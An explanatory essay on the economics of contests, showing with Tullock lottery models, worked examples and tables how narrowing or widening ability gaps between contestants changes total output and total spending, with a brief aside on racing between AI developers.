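# Leveling Contestants' Abilities and Total Effort in Contests

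## Contests, ability and the case for leveling

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everyone spends effort or money they can't get back, and only the winner or winners get a prize. Lobbying is the classic example. Two firms that want the same government contract both pay for lawyers and advertisements, but only one gets the contract. In a research race, every laboratory working on a drug pays for its own research, but only one gets the patent. Sports clubs likewise pay for players and training whether or not they win the league. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, by Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón, adds elections, lawsuits and wars to these examples, and contrasts contests with ordinary markets, where people trade things they already own instead of fighting over who will own them.

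Contestants seldom have equal ability. A firm may have better connections than its rivals, a laboratory better equipment, or a golfer a better swing. Organizers often try to offset such differences. Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2023), in *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, give the examples of golf, where good players compete under a handicap, and horse racing, where the favorites carry extra weight. They classify gender quotas and preferential university admissions in the same way. Leveling means any change that narrows the ability gap between existing contestants.

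The motive for leveling is sometimes fairness, but there is also an incentive argument that closely matched rivals try harder, which raises total effort. Whether more effort is desirable depends on the contest. Most of the models that Chowdhury and colleagues survey assume an organizer who wants as much effort as possible, which makes sense for a golf tournament or an entrance exam. It makes much less sense for bribery, where the effort is waste, and a war has no organizer. If the incentive argument is right, leveling would help someone who runs a tournament but work against someone who wants the rivals to exert less effort.

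### Tullock's lottery contest

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the standard model in 1980, in *Efficient Rent Seeking*. Rent seeking means spending resources to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly, instead of producing something. Most of the other papers in Tullock's volume assumed that rivals for a privilege would together spend its entire value. Tullock objected that this need not happen, and his model can be used to calculate how much they do spend. Total spending as a share of the prize is called dissipation.

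*The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) describes the original setting, in which two players bid for a political favor whose value both know. The higher bidder is more likely to get the favor, but not certain to, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids poorly.

In a lottery contest, the basic version of Tullock's model, each contestant's chance of winning equals that contestant's share of total output. Output means the units of effective effort that determine the chances of winning, such as hours of persuasive argument or useful experiments. The contest works like a raffle in which each contestant buys tickets and one ticket is drawn to decide the winner. The tickets represent output, so a contestant with 30 of the 40 tickets has a 75 percent chance of winning. If the prize is divisible, the same fraction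 can represent the contestant's share of the prize, and the mathematics does not change.

Contestants may differ in unit cost, which is what a contestant spends to produce one unit of output. Ability is the inverse of unit cost, so a lower unit cost means higher ability. The leader is the contestant with the highest ability, and a laggard is one with lower ability. Spending is output times unit cost. The distinction between output and spending is important because a laggard can spend a lot and produce little.

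Tullock and the other early writers mostly studied identical contestants. According to Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, unequal contestants began to attract attention only in the late 1980s, and economists have since represented strength in several ways. Some multiply the stronger contestant's effort by a constant. This is equivalent to lowering that contestant's unit cost, since someone who produces twice as much with each dollar pays half as much per unit of output. Others let the contestants value the prize differently. Another kind of advantage is a head start, which is output that a contestant has before the contest begins and does not have to pay for. In the basic model, no contestant has a head start and all of them value the prize equally.

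The lottery is a special case of the Tullock contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to their output raised to a power $r$. This power measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in output raises the chance of winning. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests* that the result is pure luck when $r = 0$, the contest is a lottery when $r = 1$, and ever higher values of $r$ approach the all-pay auction, in which the highest output wins for certain.

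### Solving the contest for two contestants

Call the prize $V$, the outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the unit costs $c_1$ and $c_2$. The first contestant's payoff is the prize times the chance of winning it, minus spending:

$$\pi_1 = V\,\frac{x_1}{x_1+x_2} - c_1x_1$$

A little more output raises the chance of winning by $x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2$ per unit. (That is the derivative of the fraction above.) It pays to add output as long as the prize times this gain exceeds the unit cost, and to stop when the two are equal:

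$$V\,\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_1$$

Solving for $x_1$ gives the best response, which is the output that earns the first contestant the most against a particular output of the rival:

$$x_1 = \sqrt{\frac{V x_2}{c_1}} - x_2$$

If the rival's output is $V/c_1$ or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the best response is to produce nothing.

As Corchón points out in *The theory of contests*, the best response under this formula rises and then falls as the rival's output increases. A weak rival takes little output to beat, and a very strong one is hardly worth fighting. With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the best response to an output of 4 is 16. It peaks at 25 when the rival also produces 25, then falls to 16 against an output of 64 and to zero against 100.

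Each contestant's best output depends on the other's, so the solution must be a pair of outputs at which neither contestant can do better by changing only their own. This is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. The contestants need not have agreed to it or like it. Corchón proves that a lottery contest with constant unit costs has exactly one equilibrium.

To find it, write the stopping condition for both contestants. The second contestant's is the same as the first's with the labels swapped:

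$$V\,\frac{x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_1, \qquad V\,\frac{x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_2$$

Now multiply the first equation by $x_1$ and the second by $x_2$. The left-hand sides become identical, so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Writing $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the chances of winning,

$$c_1x_1 = c_2x_2 = V p_1 p_2$$

So the two contestants spend the same amount, however unequal they are. Each spends the prize times $p_1p_2$, the product of their chances of winning. This product is largest when both chances are one half and shrinks as they move apart, which is why a more even lottery contest between two rivals attracts more spending.

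The chances follow from the unit costs. Equal spending means that outputs are in inverse proportion to unit costs, so

$$p_1 = \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad \text{and each spends } \; V\,\frac{c_1c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

For example, if the prize is 100, the leader's unit cost is 1 and the laggard's is 4, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and the laggard has a 20 percent chance. Each spends 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, so total spending is 32 and dissipation is 32 percent. With 16, the leader produces 16 units of output and the laggard produces 4. These outputs are consistent with each other, since 16 is the leader's best response to 4, as computed above, and the formula gives 4 as the laggard's best response to 16.

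If the two unit costs are equal, each contestant wins half the time and spends 25, for a total of 50. Baye and colleagues solve this case, with each contestant bidding a quarter of the prize. The common unit cost does not affect spending, so the total is 50 whether that cost is 1 or 4.

The table covers the cases in between. It holds the prize at 100 and the leader's unit cost at 1, and varies only the laggard's unit cost.

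| Laggard's unit cost | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Spending by each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 80% | 16 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 67% | 22.2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Total spending rises at every step, but by less each time. Cutting the laggard's unit cost from 4 to 2 produces more than two thirds of the increase from 32 to 50, although the laggard is still clearly the weaker side. So in this contest, both sides spend a good deal more even when the laggard only partly catches up.

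### The discouragement effect

The usual argument for leveling is that a wider ability gap lowers total effort. Economists call this the discouragement effect. In the version that Chowdhury and colleagues give, a contestant who faces a much stronger rival has little to gain from effort and cuts back. The stronger rival then faces less competition and cuts back too, so both put in less effort than they would in an even match. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, collect statements of this claim from other surveys, one of which describes the importance of competitive balance as "well known in the literature".

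The example makes it possible to go through this story one step at a time. Begin with two contestants at a unit cost of 1, each producing 25 units, and then raise one contestant's unit cost to 4. At the old outputs, one more unit adds about 1 to a contestant's expected winnings. That was just enough to cover a unit cost of 1 and is nowhere near enough to cover 4, so the laggard cuts back. If the leader stubbornly stayed at 25, the laggard's best response would be to drop out altogether. But a leader with no opposition has no reason to keep producing 25 units, and once the leader eases off, it becomes worth the laggard's while to compete again. The only outputs at which neither wants to move are 16 for the leader and 4 for the laggard. (The contestants really choose at the same time, so this back-and-forth is only a way of seeing why other outputs do not last.)

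The main steps hold in the example, where the laggard's output falls from 25 to 4, the leader's falls from 25 to 16, and total spending falls from 50 to 32.

The phrase "gives up" is an exaggeration, though. The laggard still spends 16, as much as the leader, for a one-in-five chance at a prize of 100. That chance is worth 20, leaving an expected profit of 4. The usual explanation for the laggard's retreat is also a little off. In Drugov and Ryvkin's summary, the weaker player's chance of winning falls, which reduces the benefit of extra effort. But at the example's equilibrium, an extra unit of output adds about 4 to the laggard's expected winnings and only about 1 to the leader's, so the laggard must be holding back because of what that unit costs to produce.

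Leveling also shifts expected profit from the leader to the laggard. With unit costs of 1 and 4, the leader expects to keep 64 after spending and the laggard 4. If the laggard's unit cost falls to 1, each expects to keep 25. The leader loses 39, of which 21 goes to the laggard and 18 to extra spending by both contestants. Laggards therefore have good reason to ask for leveling, or to arrange it themselves, even though it raises total spending.

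All this applies to one model with two contestants, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that there is none, at least for single-round contests, because the answer can depend on how one widens the gap.

### Theft and entry in a race between AI developers

Suppose that the contestants are companies developing AI, and that the prize is a dominant position in the market or some military advantage. One company leads and another trails. The trailing company might catch up by stealing the leader's technology, which would be leveling by theft, or a new developer might join the race. Both are reasons to worry about racing, and it would be useful to know which adds more to it. If theft lowers the trailing company's unit cost from 4 to 1, the lottery contest predicts that total spending rises from 32 to 50, so a new rival would have to raise spending above 50 to add more.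 But which adds more, and by how much, depends on several modeling choices. Racing might mean the money that developers spend or the capability that they produce with it. The stolen technology might make the thief's further work cheaper, or it might only provide a head start in the form of finished work. The newcomer might be nearly as able as the leader or far behind. A small lead in capability might bring a slightly better chance of winning, as in a lottery, or nearly the whole prize.

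## Defining effort and defining a narrower gap

Total effort can mean total output or total spending, and a change in ability can raise one while lowering the other. In the lottery contest, both totals have short formulas. Adding the two contestants' stopping conditions gives total output $X$, and adding what they spend gives total spending $S$:

$$X = \frac{V}{c_1+c_2}, \qquad S = \frac{2V c_1c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2}$$

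Total output depends on the sum of the unit costs. Total spending depends only on their ratio.

### Output or spending

In the even match with a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1, each contestant produces 25 units. If one of them halves its unit cost to 0.5, its output rises to 44.4 and the other's falls to 22.2, so total output rises from 50 to 66.7. Each now spends 22.2, so total spending falls from 50 to 44.4. Widening the gap therefore appears to have a discouragement effect if effort is measured by spending, but total effort rises if it is measured by output.

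"Closing a gap" is just as ambiguous. With unit costs of 1 and 4, an organizer could train the weaker contestant until both unit costs are 1, or handicap the stronger one until both are 4.

| Change | Unit costs | Total output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 4 | 20 | 32 |
| Improve the laggard | 1 and 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Worsen the leader | 4 and 4 | 12.5 | 50 |

Training the weaker contestant and hobbling the stronger one both make the match even and raise spending to 50, but output is four times as high after training as after hobbling. Horse racing hobbles favorites by making them carry extra weight, which may suit a racecourse because its customers pay to see close finishes. If a government hobbled the better of two vaccine laboratories, it would get less research while the laboratories spent more.

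The total to use is spending if the concern is waste, as with lobbying, and output if the concern is how much research gets done or how much damage two armies do. Someone who cares about both should report the two totals separately.

The effect of a gap also depends on whether the contestants differ in their costs or in how much they value the prize. Suppose that both have a unit cost of 1 and value the prize at 100, and then one's valuation rises to 200. Doubling a contestant's valuation has the same effect on their choice of output as halving their unit cost, so total output again rises from 50 to 66.7. But each unit still costs 1, so total spending also rises to 66.7. In a two-contestant lottery, a gap in valuations can therefore raise total spending, whereas a gap in unit costs always lowers it.

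### What stays fixed while the gap changes

Even with output as the measure, "a wider gap" can mean several things. In the earlier example, two contestants each have a unit cost of 1, and so an ability of 1, and total output is 50. If one ability rises to 1.5 and the other falls to 0.5, the average ability is still 1, but total output falls to 37.5. If instead one unit cost rises to 1.5 and the other falls to 0.5, the average unit cost is still 1, and total output stays at 50. In both cases, one contestant is now three times as able as the other.

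The next table shows more ways to get from equal abilities of 1 to the same three-to-one gap.

| What stays at 1 | Abilities afterwards | Total output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker contestant's ability | 3 and 1 | 75 | 37.5 |
| The average squared unit cost | 2.24 and 0.75 | 55.9 | 37.5 |
| The average unit cost | 2 and 0.67 | 50 | 37.5 |
| The product of the abilities | 1.73 and 0.58 | 43.3 | 37.5 |
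| The average ability | 1.5 and 0.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| The stronger contestant's ability | 1 and 0.33 | 25 | 37.5 |

Spending is the same in every row because the ratio of the unit costs is the same, but output ranges from half to one and a half times its original level. Whether a three-to-one gap lowers output therefore depends on how each contestant's unit cost changed.

### Relative and absolute types

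Drugov and Ryvkin turn this observation into a general result for single-round contests between two contestants. They use the word "type" for whatever makes one contestant stronger than another, and they classify contest models by whether total effort changes when the types of two equal contestants change by the same amount. If total effort stays the same, the model has relative types, meaning that only the comparison between the contestants matters. If it changes, the model has absolute types.

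Spending in the lottery contest meets the test for relative types, since two equally able contestants spend 50 between them at any common unit cost. Output has absolute types, because two equally able contestants produce more when both are more able. These are the same contest with effort measured in two ways, because multiplying a contestant's effort is equivalent to lowering that contestant's unit cost, though Drugov and Ryvkin list them as separate models.

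With relative types, a wider gap is easy to define. The stronger contestant gets stronger, the weaker one gets weaker, or both. In the usual models, total effort then moves in one direction as the gap grows, but it need not fall. Drugov and Ryvkin give an example in which total effort is the ability ratio plus its inverse, so it is lowest when the contestants are equally able.

The example is a tournament of the kind that the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, in which each contestant's result is effort plus luck and the better result wins. The prize is 1, and an effort of $e$ costs $e^2/2$. The difference in luck between the contestants is equally likely to fall anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. If the leader's ability is $\tau$ times the laggard's, each unit of the leader's effort counts for $\tau$ units and each unit of the laggard's counts for $1/\tau$. Because luck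 is spread evenly, a contestant gains the same from another unit whatever the rival does. The leader therefore chooses an effort of $\tau$ and the laggard chooses $1/\tau$, for a total of

$$\tau + \frac{1}{\tau}$$

This is 2 when the abilities are equal and about 2.01 when the leader is 10 percent better.

With these numbers, two equal contestants only just break even, and if there is any gap between them, the laggard would do better to make no effort. Doubling the range of luck halves both efforts and lets the laggard expect a profit. If the leader is then 25 percent better, the leader's effort rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and the laggard's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so total effort rises from 1 to 1.025. The total cost of effort also rises, from 0.25 to 0.275, so there is a small increase whether one counts effort or its cost.

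In this example, the leader works harder as the gap grows, whereas in the usual story both contestants cut back. Drugov and Ryvkin show that this is typical of relative types. Near equality, one contestant's effort generally rises by about as much as the other's falls, so total effort changes only slightly. They know of only one widely used model in which both contestants cut back, and they describe it as a knife-edge case. It has two versions, the lottery with ability multiplying effort and the Lazear–Rosen tournament with ability added to effort. Most people learn this model first, which may help explain why the discouragement effect seems like a general rule.

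### Which average describes the contest

For absolute types, Drugov and Ryvkin prove that every contest has its own average of the contestants' types, which they call a generalized mean. Replacing both contestants with two equals whose type is this mean leaves total effort unchanged. The mean must increase with each type, stay the same if the contestants swap types, and equal the contestants' type when both have the same one.

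For output in the lottery contest, the right average is the harmonic mean, the inverse of the average unit cost. Abilities of 1.5 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.75, and two contestants who both have ability 0.75 would also produce 37.5 in total. The right average differs in other contests. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, a contestant with a higher type gains more from winning, and losing to a higher type hurts more, so both contestants have the same amount at stake, the ordinary average of the two types. Spreading the types around that average does not change total effort.

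The familiar averages all belong to one family, the power means. For abilities $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$M_\rho = \left(\frac{a_1^{\rho}+a_2^{\rho}}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the ordinary average and $\rho = -1$ the harmonic mean. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. It approaches the higher ability when $\rho$ is very large and the lower ability when $\rho$ is very negative.

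Suppose a contest's own average is the power mean with $\rho = \rho_0$. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that widening the gap while keeping a different power mean fixed lowers total effort if that mean has $\rho > \rho_0$ and raises it if $\rho < \rho_0$. In the table of three-to-one gaps, $\rho$ increases from top to bottom. Output stays at 50 in the row for the contest's own average, $\rho = -1$, and is higher in the rows above and lower in the rows below.

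The reason is that widening the gap makes one contestant better, so they produce more, and the other worse, so they produce less. The average held fixed determines how much better one must get for each step that the other gets worse. If that improvement is large enough, total effort rises. Since $\rho$ can be any number, there is always some average that makes total effort rise with the gap and another that makes it fall.

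Lottery output rises with the gap only if one holds fixed something below the harmonic mean, such as the average squared unit cost, and it is hard to think of a reason to do that. The two ends of the family matter much more in practice, because they correspond to ordinary events that widen the gap. Improving only the leader keeps the lower ability fixed and raises output, while worsening only the laggard keeps the higher ability fixed and lowers output.

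Most real changes affect both the gap between contestants and their general level of ability. Drugov and Ryvkin separate the two effects by first moving both contestants to their new average and then spreading them apart. In the earlier example, one of two equals halved its unit cost, which took the abilities from 1 and 1 to 2 and 1. Moving both to the new average ability of 1.5 raises output from 50 to 75, and spreading them to 2 and 1 lowers it to 66.7, so by this method the gap reduces output by 8.3 units. It would be equally valid to use the average unit cost, which is now 0.75. Moving both contestants to that cost raises output from 50 to 66.7, and spreading them apart leaves output unchanged.

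The simplest way to judge an actual event is to leave the two effects combined. If the laggard hires better engineers, one can compare total effort before and after using the actual abilities. An average is necessary only for a claim about the gap itself, and the choice of average matters less when the gap is small. Moving abilities from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 lowers output only slightly, from 50 to 49.5, and making the same change to unit costs leaves it at 50. Raising just one ability to 1.1 has a much bigger effect, increasing output to 52.4.

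### Costs that rise with output

So far, each further unit of effort in the lottery contest has cost a contestant the same as the last, but in many contests each further unit is harder than the last. Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, studied how small differences in ability affect total effort in such contests. He kept average ability fixed and approximated total effort near the point where everyone is equally able. To a first approximation, gains and losses cancel and total effort does not change. The next term is proportional to the variance of abilities, and its sign depends on how sharply costs curve upward. More variation raises total effort if costs do not curve too sharply, and lowers it if they curve sharply enough. This holds whether or not the contestants know each other's abilities.

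For a lottery between two contestants, the same kind of approximation gives an exact condition. Let each contestant pay $k\,g(x)$ for an output of $x$, where the cost multiplier $k$ is slightly above 1 for one contestant and below 1 by the same amount for the other. If $x$ is what each would produce at $k=1$, this small gap raises total output when

$$2g''(x)\left[g''(x)+\frac{g'(x)}{x}\right] > g'(x)\,g'''(x)$$

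and lowers it when the inequality points the other way. Here $g'$ is the cost of one more unit, $g''$ is how fast that cost rises, and $g'''$ is how fast the rise itself speeds up. With a constant cost per unit, both sides are zero and output does not change, as in the earlier example with an average unit cost of 1.

Quadratic costs satisfy the condition, as do cubic and higher powers. If the prize is 100 and output costs $kx^2/2$, two contestants with $k=1$ produce 10 units in total. Changing $k$ to 0.5 for one and 1.5 for the other raises the total to 10.7. The match stays closer than it would with constant unit costs because the rising cost of further output restrains the leader, who wins 63 percent of the time instead of 75 percent. The condition fails only when the cost of further output accelerates very sharply, for instance because both contestants are already close to a physical limit.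 Lower costs then barely raise the leader's output, while the laggard can still cut back.

The effect of a gap also depends on which average is held fixed. If the average of $1/k$ stays at 1 instead of the average of $k$, the same three-to-one gap with quadratic costs lowers output from 10 to 9.3. Assuming curved costs therefore establishes neither the general claim that gaps reduce effort nor the opposite claim.

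### Equal effort from unequal contestants

*Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) studies contests in which the better result wins, and each contestant's result depends on effort and on skill that varies from one occasion to the next. Everyone knows how likely each contestant is to have a given level of skill, but nobody knows in advance what it will be. The paper shows that two contestants with different distributions of skill can have an equilibrium in which both make the same effort.

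The argument starts from the fact that a little more effort changes the outcome only if the contestants would otherwise have tied. When both make the same effort, a tie means that their skills on the day are equal. Such a tie is exactly as likely for one contestant as for the other, and breaking it is worth as much to both. Both therefore stop at the same effort $e$, which satisfies

$$V\int a(x)\,f_1(x)\,f_2(x)\,dx = c'(e)$$

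In this formula, $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ measure how likely each contestant is to have skill $x$ on the day. $a(x)$ is how much extra skill in a rival a little more effort can make up for, and $c'(e)$ is the cost of that extra effort.

A wider gap raises effort if it makes ties more likely or makes effort more useful in a tie. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which skill adds to effort and both contestants have an average skill of 0.75. One contestant's skill follows an exponential distribution, so it is usually low but occasionally very high. The other contestant is steadier, with skill equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Lowering the steadier contestant's average to about 0.69 raises each contestant's effort from 0.499 to 0.543.

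The change widened the gap in average skill but narrowed the gap in winning chances. When the averages are equal, the steady contestant wins 63 percent of the time at equal effort, because the erratic one is usually below average. After the change, the steady contestant wins 59 percent of the time. The result therefore fits the ordinary case for leveling better than it first appears to. If the steady contestant's skill is raised by the same amount instead, effort falls to 0.46.

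In another of their examples, skill multiplies effort. Both contestants start with an average skill of 0.5, and raising one contestant's average to about 0.56 raises each contestant's effort from 0.707 to 0.75. This time the chances of winning do become less equal, but the change also makes one contestant better and effort more productive. Lowering that contestant's average to about 0.44 instead opens a gap of the same size and reduces each contestant's effort to 0.66. The general level of skill accounts for much of the change in effort, as it did when one of two equals halved its unit cost.

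These examples show that equal average skill does not always maximize effort, but they are less convincing as evidence that the gap itself motivates people. In an earlier version of the paper, *A General Framework for Studying Contests* (2019), Bastani and colleagues note that when effort rises with the gap, the weaker contestant expects to lose money by taking part once the gap is wide enough. That contestant would then prefer to make no effort, so the equilibrium with equal efforts breaks down. That equilibrium also generally fails with three or more unequal contestants.

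### Whether the leader's effort helps or hurts the laggard

Another assumption of Tullock's contest is that when the leader produces more, the laggard gains less from each additional unit. In the example with outputs of 16 and 4, another unit from the laggard adds about 4 to the laggard's expected winnings. If the leader produced 20 units instead of 16, that unit would add only about 3.5.

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) calls this suppression and shows that it holds in Tullock contests at every level of decisiveness. The paper calls the reverse effect empowerment. In one of its examples, if a patent system gives the leading firm exclusive control of a line of research, more research by that firm makes its rival's research less effective. If knowledge instead spreads easily through imitation and people changing jobs, more research by the leader can make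 the rival's research more effective.

Their own model allows both possibilities. For outputs $x$ and $y$, the first contestant's chance of winning is

$$\frac12 + (x-y)\left[A - B(x+y) + Dxy\right]$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive and the chance can't go below zero or above one. A positive $D$ means suppression and a negative $D$ means empowerment. Each contestant has a private unit cost, drawn at random from the same range of possibilities. A wider range makes the rival's output harder to predict, and this unpredictability reduces the expected gain from another unit if $D$ is positive and increases it if $D$ is negative. More uncertainty about costs therefore lowers average effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment, at least as long as every contestant still takes part.

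Sorokin and Matros assume that costs are equal when they are public, so their result is about gaps that contestants can't see. It doesn't directly show what happens when everyone knows who the laggard is, but it is a good reason to ask how a leader's effort affects a laggard before applying an answer from a Tullock contest.

### What to write down before solving

Drugov and Ryvkin reject the claim that leveling never reduces total effort. If it were true, an organizer would never have to choose between effort and fairness. They do not argue against leveling itself. The model with a discouragement effect may be the one that best fits a particular contest, and people may be discouraged for psychological reasons that standard models leave out. An organizer may also have other reasons to level, and may reasonably accept less effort in return for a fairer contest.

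Anyone who wants to know what leveling would do in a particular contest should therefore write down the following before solving anything:

1. The total that matters, which may be output, spending or both, and its units.
2. The source of the gap. The contestants may differ in unit cost, in how much they value the prize, in how reliable their skill is, or in a head start.
3. Every contestant's ability before and after the change. "The gap halves" is not enough, because it doesn't reveal whether the laggard improved or the leader got worse.
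4. Whether the question is about the whole change or only about the gap. If it is only about the gap, write down which average stays fixed and why that one.
5. How the cost of another unit changes as a contestant produces more.
6. How outputs determine the winner, including whether more output from the leader makes the laggard's effort more or less effective.
7. What the contestants know about their own and each other's abilities when they choose their effort.
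8. Whether the laggard can stay out at no cost. If so, check that the laggard's expected winnings in the solution at least cover the laggard's spending.

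## Working out the effect with three or more contestants

With only two contestants, anything that helps the weaker one makes the contest more even. With three, helping the middle contestant narrows the gap with the leader but widens the gap with the last, so total effort can rise or fall.

### Total output and who stays active

In a lottery contest with total output $X$, the stopping condition for contestant $i$ takes the same form as before:

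$$V\,\frac{X-x_i}{X^2} = c_i$$

The chance of winning, $p_i$, is $x_i/X$, so this rearranges to

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{c_iX}{V}$$

A contestant's chance of winning therefore depends only on their own unit cost and on total output. It doesn't matter how the rivals divide the rest of the output among themselves. Now add up this equation for all $n$ active contestants. The chances on the left sum to 1, and solving for $X$ gives

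$$X = \frac{V(n-1)}{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}$$

With a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 and 4, total output is 100 × 1 / 5 = 20, which equals the sum of the 16 and 4 units found earlier.

The equation for $p_i$ also determines who takes part. Since a chance can't be negative, contestant $i$ is active only if unit cost times total output is below the prize, or $c_iX < V$. For someone who has produced nothing, the first unit of output adds about $V/X$ to expected winnings, so it isn't worth producing if it costs more than that. In the example $V/X$ is 5, so a third contestant with a unit cost of 6 would stay out.

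There is a circularity here, because total output depends on who is active and who is active depends on total output. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved the lottery contest for any number of contestants who differ in ability or in how much they value the prize. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2010), in *Leveling the Lobbying Process*, credit Stein with a simple way around the circularity. List the contestants from the lowest unit cost to the highest. The contestant in position $k$ is active if

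$$(k-1)\,c_k < c_1+c_2+\dots+c_k$$

and once one contestant fails this test, so does everyone further down the list. Franke and colleagues give an example in which the first three unit costs are 2, 3 and 3.5. A fourth contestant with a unit cost of 4 is active, because 3 × 4 = 12 is less than the sum of 12.5. At a unit cost of 4.5 the comparison is 13.5 against 13, and the fourth contestant stays out.

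In *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, Cornes and Hartley (2001) use the equation for $p_i$ to explain why the equilibrium is unique. Each contestant's chance of winning falls in a straight line as total output rises, and reaches zero at $V/c_i$, which they call the dropout point. The sum of the chances falls too, so it can equal 1 at only one level of total output.

Enough able contestants can also keep out everyone else. If leaders have a unit cost of 1 and laggards 1.25, the handicap is mild in a two-contestant match, where the laggard wins 44 percent of the time. But five leaders produce 80 units between them, and 1.25 × 80 equals the prize of 100, so no laggard produces anything, however many laggards there are. Leveling may then have no effect. Cutting a laggard's unit cost from 2 to 1.25 changes no one's output, and the laggard starts producing only if the cost falls further.

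### Spending and the effective number of contestants

Spending is also easy to calculate. The equation for $p_i$ implies that $c_iX = V(1-p_i)$. Multiplying both sides by $p_i$ gives what contestant $i$ spends:

$$c_ix_i = V\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

Adding this up over all contestants and dividing by the prize gives dissipation:

$$\frac{S}{V} = 1-\left(p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots+p_n^2\right) = 1-\frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the effective number of contestants, defined as one divided by the sum of the squared chances of winning. It equals the actual number of contestants if all the chances are equal, and is lower otherwise. In the running example the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, their squares add up to 0.68, and $N$ is 1.47. Dissipation is 1 − 0.68 = 32 percent, as before.

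This is a calculation, not a separate theory of motivation. Unit costs determine the chances of winning, and those chances determine both $N$ and spending. The calculation is still useful because someone with a good estimate of the chances (from betting odds, say) can work out dissipation without knowing anyone's costs. The result is only as good as the assumptions of the lottery contest, including constant unit costs and a prize that everyone values equally.

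Two contestants always spend the same amount, but with three or more, the stronger of any two spends more, because

$$p_i(1-p_i)-p_j(1-p_j) = (p_i-p_j)(1-p_i-p_j)$$

and the last factor is positive whenever someone else has a chance of winning. *Player strength and effort in contests* (2024) finds the same ranking in winner-takes-all contests more generally, and the opposite one in contests where everyone except the loser gets a prize.

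Cornes and Hartley prove that dissipation with $m$ active contestants is at most $(m-1)/m$, and that it reaches this limit only if all are equally able. The limit is 50 percent for two contestants, 67 percent for three and 90 percent for ten. So complete leveling maximizes spending in a lottery contest if the number of active contestants stays the same. Partial leveling raises spending less reliably, as the next example shows.

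In the version published in 2005, Cornes and Hartley conclude that total spending approaches the whole prize in very large contests, even if the contestants differ. Leveling can therefore add little to total spending in such contests. This conclusion requires that the first unit of output have a real cost. If costs are quadratic, the first bit of output costs almost nothing, so nobody drops out. Each contestant then spends half as much as the formula above gives for the same chance of winning, and dissipation stays below 50 percent no matter how many take part.

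### Whose gap closes

Three contestants with unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 compete for a prize of 100. The first row of the table shows what they do without leveling, and the other rows show three ways of leveling.

| Unit costs | Chances of winning | Effective number | Total output | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2, 1.4 | 44%, 33%, 22% | 2.79 | 55.6 | 64.2 |
| 1, 1, 1.4 | 41%, 41%, 18% | 2.70 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
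| 1, 1.2, 1.2 | 41%, 29%, 29% | 2.92 | 58.8 | 65.7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Bringing the second contestant level with the first lowers total spending from 64.2 to 63.0. The second contestant spends 2.0 more, but the leader spends 0.5 less and the third contestant 2.8 less. The third contestant cuts back the most because a rise in total output lowers each contestant's chance of winning in proportion to their unit cost. Each additional unit lowers the leader's chance by one percentage point and the third contestant's by 1.4 points.

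Bringing the third contestant level with the second raises total spending to 65.7. This time the improving contestant spends 3.5 more, which exceeds the combined cuts of 1.5 by the second contestant and 0.5 by the leader. Both changes raise total output to 58.8, because total output depends only on the sum of the unit costs and each change lowers that sum by 0.2.

Differentiating total spending with respect to one contestant's unit cost gives a test for small changes. Making contestant $k$ slightly more able raises total spending if

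$$p_k < \frac{\text{dissipation}}{n-1}$$

and lowers it if $p_k$ is above that level. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 64.2 / 2 = 32.1 percent. The second contestant, with a 33.3 percent chance, is just above it and the third is well below. With two contestants, the laggard is always below the threshold and the leader always above it, so helping the laggard always raises spending. With more than two, the threshold is never higher than an even share of the chances, because dissipation is never higher than $(n-1)/n$. Helping someone who already wins as often as the average contestant therefore lowers spending, unless everyone is equal to begin with.

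Closing the gap between the two strongest contestants may even cause the weakest to drop out. With unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 2, total output is 47.6 and total spending is 54.0, of which the third contestant spends 4.5. If the second contestant's unit cost falls to 1, total output rises to 50, and at that point the third contestant has no reason to produce anything. Total spending falls to 50.

Reducing any active contestant's unit cost raises total output in a lottery contest, even if another contestant drops out as a result. Reichel (2025), in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision*, derives the same result for quadratic costs, in a model of triathletes who save energy by swimming in each other's wake. So if the goal is total output, it mostly doesn't matter whose gap closes, at least when the gap closes because a weaker contestant improves.

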